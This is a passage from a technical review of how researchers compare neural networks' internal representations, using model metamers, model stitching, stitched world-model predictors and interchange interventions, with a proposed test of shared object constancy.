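4. Repeat this 24,000 times.
5. Keep the result only if its activity matches the photograph's more closely than chance would allow, judged against a million random pairs of pictures, and the network puts both images in the same category.

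Suppose a layer outputs only the sum of two pixels. A photograph with pixel values of 3 and 5 gives 8. If the noise image starts at 1 and 1, the procedure raises both pixels equally until they reach 4 and 4. Later layers receive an 8 in both cases, so they produce the same output for both images. The metamer shows that this layer has discarded the difference between the pixels.

If an encoder registered only visual angle, a 20 cm cube at 2 m would be a metamer of a 10 cm cube at 1 m. The procedure can find invariances in a network that nobody thought to test.

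### How well people recognise metamers

Feather and colleagues started with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, clocks and knives. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons to name the category. Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people named 89 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

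The main experiments used ten standard vision networks, with about 20 participants for each set of five. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and for most models people could fully recognise them. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers and were near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as well as they classified the photographs. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

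The test is lenient because people only had to name the category, however many differences from the photograph they noticed. It also detects only invariances that a network has and people lack, so a network that passed every image along unchanged would score perfectly without recognising anything.

The results show that a high correlation can reveal little about invariance. Five of the networks ranked between 1st and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, with three in the top four. Across 26 models, Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between benchmark scores and how well people recognised the metamers.

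They also tried several changes to the networks. One was *adversarial training*, which searches for tiny alterations to a picture that would make the network misclassify it, then trains the network to classify the altered picture correctly.

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised learning instead of labels | Some improvement at middle layers, still near chance at the last |
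| Training pictures with altered textures, so that shape matters more | No improvement |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, though late-layer metamers remained harder than photographs |
| Random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones | No comparable improvement |
| Filtering out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution | Large improvement at middle layers, little at the last |

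The self-supervised networks included SimCLR and BYOL, whose training directly rewards invariance to changes such as cropping. They had evidently also learned many invariances they were not trained to have.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. If all the networks discarded the same information, they should have recognised each other's metamers, so much of what a network discards must be specific to it. Across 219 layers of the vision models, the metamers that people recognised best were also the ones other networks recognised best. Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, so it seems to remove some of the invariances specific to that network.

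Two networks can therefore agree about almost every photograph and still have different invariances. This is evidence against the claim that networks converge on one model of reality, but it is weaker evidence against shared object constancy. Networks don't encounter noise-like images in training, so training does little to constrain how they respond to them. Feather and colleagues did not test whether networks disagree about a mug that turns or moves away.

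People may have individual invariances too. Researchers can't make human metamers by the same procedure, because it requires access to all of a system's weights and responses. Feather and colleagues reply that a recognition system need not have such invariances, since changes in training reduced them in models. This shows that they are avoidable, but human brains could still have them.

Feather and colleagues also suggest that brains may represent an object's identity and its pose in separate directions of their activity, instead of discarding the pose. Such a representation would be equivariant with a stable component, like that of the encoder that outputs size and distance separately. A system like this could recognise an object from any side and still have few metamers, because a change of pose would always change its activity.

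### Later work on metamers

If each network has its own invariances, an image that is a metamer for several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adjusting an image for one network after another, ten steps at a time. Late-layer metamers made with four convolutional networks were recognisable, as were those made with three adversarially trained networks. Metamers made with single networks remained unrecognisable, so the improvement came from combining networks. However, metamers made with four ordinary transformers were not recognisable. Recognition was tested on other networks, not on people.

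In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used human feedback to make the images. They started with a photograph and changed it in directions defined by the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Participants saw the original and the altered version for 0.2 seconds each, then a third picture, and reported which of the two it matched. The program made the next change larger or smaller based on their answers, which revealed how far the photograph could be altered before people noticed.

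People were less sensitive to changes in the network's low-level features than to changes in its high-level ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that people and the network match less well at early stages of processing. Feather and colleagues found the mismatch in late layers, but the two results may not conflict because the studies tested for opposite failures. Feather and colleagues looked for images that are equivalent for a network but not for people, while Kamao and colleagues looked for images that people can't tell apart although the network's activity differs. Kamao's features also summarise texture across the whole picture, so we can infer little from the result about the shape or size of individual objects.

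It's unclear whether newer models have narrowed the gap with people. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to graph neural networks and notes that no change in training fully closed the gap in the original study. To test whether multi-view learning does better, researchers would have to show people metamers from models such as VGGT.

### Joining two networks with an adapter

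In *model stitching*, researchers cut two trained networks in the middle and join the front half of one to the back half of the other. Between them they put an *adapter*, a small trainable layer that converts the first network's activity into a form the second can use. A common choice is

T(h) = Wh + b,

where h is the activity of the front half, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The researchers freeze both halves, train only the adapter, and test whether the joined network still performs the task.

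Suppose the front network represents a cube by its size in tenths of a metre and its distance in metres, so a 10 cm cube at 2 m gives (1, 2). The back network takes distance then size, both in centimetres, and computes from them how far to open a hand. An adapter that swaps the two numbers and multiplies the size by 10 and the distance by 100 turns (1, 2) into (200, 10), and the hand opens correctly.

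But an adapter can also succeed when the front network has no variable for size. Suppose the front network encodes only material, as 1 for cork and 0 for felt. In the house where cork cubes are 10 cm and felt ones 20 cm, the adapter can calculate the size as 20 − 10 × material. The joined network opens the hand correctly for every cube that fits this pattern but fails for a 20 cm cork cube.

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that real networks can be stitched together successfully even when they rely on very different features. Even clustered random noise can be stitched into image classifiers, presumably because the adapter can learn to map each cluster to a category.

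Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, used metamers to make the test stricter. They trained one network on pictures in which a coloured pixel indicated the category. The network did little better than chance on ordinary pictures. They then stitched its late layers into a normal classifier in the usual way, using pictures with the pixel, and the joined network still agreed closely with the normal classifier.

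They then replaced the adapter's training pictures with metamers for the front network, and trained the adapter to reproduce the normal classifier's answers to them. If two networks rely on similar features, a metamer for one should still be informative to the other, and the adapter can learn a useful conversion. For the network that relied on the coloured pixel, agreement fell to chance. Agreement stayed high when the adapter trained on the same metamers with the correct categories instead, so the metamers alone did not cause the drop. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they judged the method by whether its results made sense in cases like this one.

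A network that encodes both size and material can supply all the information that a material-only network uses, but the material-only network can't supply information about size. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires stitching to succeed in both directions before two representations count as functionally similar.

### Stitching world models together

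In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied both similarity scores and stitching to networks that predict what will happen next. A frozen encoder turns each camera image into embeddings. A six-layer transformer, the *predictor*, learns to predict the next image's embeddings from recent embeddings and the agent's actions. A planning program tries many action sequences in the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the embedding of a goal image.

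The encoders came from four families: DINOv2, MAE, ResNet and SigLIP, which learns from images and text. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each encoder in five simulated environments, two for navigation and the other three for pushing an object, moving a rope and moving granular material. They compared the predictors by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, using the predictor for the smallest DINOv2 encoder as the reference because it worked well for planning.

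After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually agreed with the reference less than their encoders had. Agreement often rose over the next nine passes, especially for SigLIP and MAE. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders during those passes, so the rise wasn't simply a return to their initial similarity. With up to 50 passes, the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, but agreement did not keep rising.

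The ResNet predictor remained separate from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. But they also say that ResNet's output doesn't fit the patch-based format used for stitching, so the form of the predictor's input may have caused the separation.

Agreement was also partly independent of planning skill. In the maze environment, the ResNet predictor succeeded 76 per cent of the time and the predictors for the three larger DINOv2 encoders succeeded 72 to 74 per cent of the time, yet those three were much closer to the reference. However, a separate visualisation suggested that the ResNet predictor moved towards the others in this environment, where it planned well.

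For the stitching test, the researchers joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They used only the two navigation environments and left ResNet out. The table shows how often planning succeeded.

| Predictor | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP | 100% | 86% |
| MAE | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2, then SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP, then DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
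| DINOv2, then MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP, then MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE, then DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE, then SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

All the rates are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 trials per rate. If so, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points, and most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. MAE's rates are also uncertain, because the text of the study gives 90 and 66 per cent.

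In the maze, every combination kept most of its planning ability. In the other environment, stitching DINOv2 and SigLIP together lowered planning success by more than 20 points in either direction, and combinations that began with MAE failed almost completely. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to MAE's weaker planning there. But MAE's early layers contain enough information for its own later layers to succeed more than half the time. This suggests that the later layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP couldn't use MAE's internal state, at least through this adapter. By the two-way standard, MAE and DINOv2 are not functionally similar in that environment.

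Li and colleagues also report a *retention score*, which divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two original rates. This inflates the scores of weak models. Two predictors that each succeed half the time would score 2 if the stitched version also succeeded half the time. The raw rates are easier to interpret.

The successes are hard to interpret too, because the two-layer adapter was more powerful than a linear conversion. The researchers also trained another two-layer network to convert the final output, and both networks could have added structure of their own. Stitching in an untrained predictor would have shown how well they performed without a trained one, but Li and colleagues didn't report this control. They also chose where to cut the networks by testing one pair in the same two environments. Cutting after the first layer gave that pair a success rate of only 30 per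 cent in the harder environment.

Even a perfect stitch would not have shown whether the predictors' similarity came from a shared world model or a shared training signal. All the predictors had the same design, task and training environments, so they would be expected to become more alike under either explanation. Li and colleagues describe next-state prediction as the pressure that causes convergence. The study is better evidence that predictors can overcome some differences in their encoders than that they would converge without a common task.

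### Swapping only one variable

A stitch replaces the second network's whole internal state, so it can't show whether the two networks share a variable for size in particular. Researchers can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which copies the value of one variable from one state into another and leaves the rest unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes scoring these tests by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of new interventions after which the network gives the answer it should give if only that variable had changed.

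Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this from one network to two. The method learns a rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, that lines up the relevant variable in the same positions. If D selects those positions, the new state of network B is

h_new = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A],

where h_A and h_B are the original states and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. (The formula assumes that both states have the same length.) Suppose that after rotation each state consists of size in tenths of a metre and distance in metres. Network A has a 20 cm cube at 1 m, or (2, 1), and network B has a 10 cm cube at 2 m, or (1, 2). Copying only the size gives B the state (2, 2). B should now predict an image of 0.1 radian instead of 0.05, and an image of 0.05 if the cube moves back to 4 m.

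Grant tested the method mainly on small networks that learned to count symbols. The internal states of a recurrent network and a transformer looked quite similar on two measures, including centred kernel alignment, but swaps between them mostly failed because the transformer works out the count afresh at each step instead of storing it. In another test, stitching between two recurrent networks succeeded almost perfectly even with an adapter that passed on only two dimensions. Grant points out that an adapter can draw on activity that has no effect on the first network's own behaviour, which makes success too easy. His method trains on swaps in both directions and within each network, and he reports the result for the worst direction.

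Grant also compared recurrent networks that had learned different counting tasks. One had to reproduce a number, another had to give its remainder after division by four, and a third had to round it to the nearest multiple of three. Each network had a variable for number, but these variables did not transfer fully between tasks. This fits the training-signal explanation, but the tasks also required different information. A network that only needs the remainder can discard the full count.

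A decisive test of object constancy would therefore need two systems that must both represent an object's size but learn it from different signals. One network could learn only from video, by predicting how a scene will look after the camera moves. The other could learn only from a simulated hand, by predicting where its fingers will meet the object. Researchers would fit the rotations using the house's ordinary cubes, then swap sizes involving 20 cm cork cubes and shapes that neither network had encountered. Copying a size from the touch network into the video network should change the predicted size of the object's image, and copying a size the other way should change where the touch network predicts the fingers will stop. Predictions that don't depend on size should stay the same.

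The same design would work for shape. Suppose the video network is shown a circular disc tilted by 60 degrees, so that its image is half as high as it is wide. If researchers replace the network's representation of the disc's shape with one copied from an ellipse half as high as it is wide, and leave the tilt unchanged, the predicted image should become a quarter as high as it is wide. To test identity, they could use two identical-looking toys that go behind different screens. Swapping the identities should change where the network predicts that a particular toy will reappear, but not how it will look.

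To control for what the rotations can achieve by themselves, researchers should repeat the test with untrained networks and with randomly chosen parts of the activity. They should also compare the result with that of swaps between two networks trained on the same signal. If size transferred nearly as well between the touch and video networks as between two video networks, a common training signal could hardly explain it, except in the sense that both signals come from the same objects. A failed transfer would be less informative, because the two networks might encode size in forms that a rotation can't match.

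Animals and infants are much harder to test in this way. Grant proposes a variant for brains that researchers can record but not control. It uses earlier recordings to estimate what the brain's state should look like after a swap. He tried it only on artificial networks, treating one as though he couldn't alter it. To confirm that a swapped variable affects an animal's behaviour, researchers would still have to change the animal's brain activity directly, for example by stimulating neurons with light.
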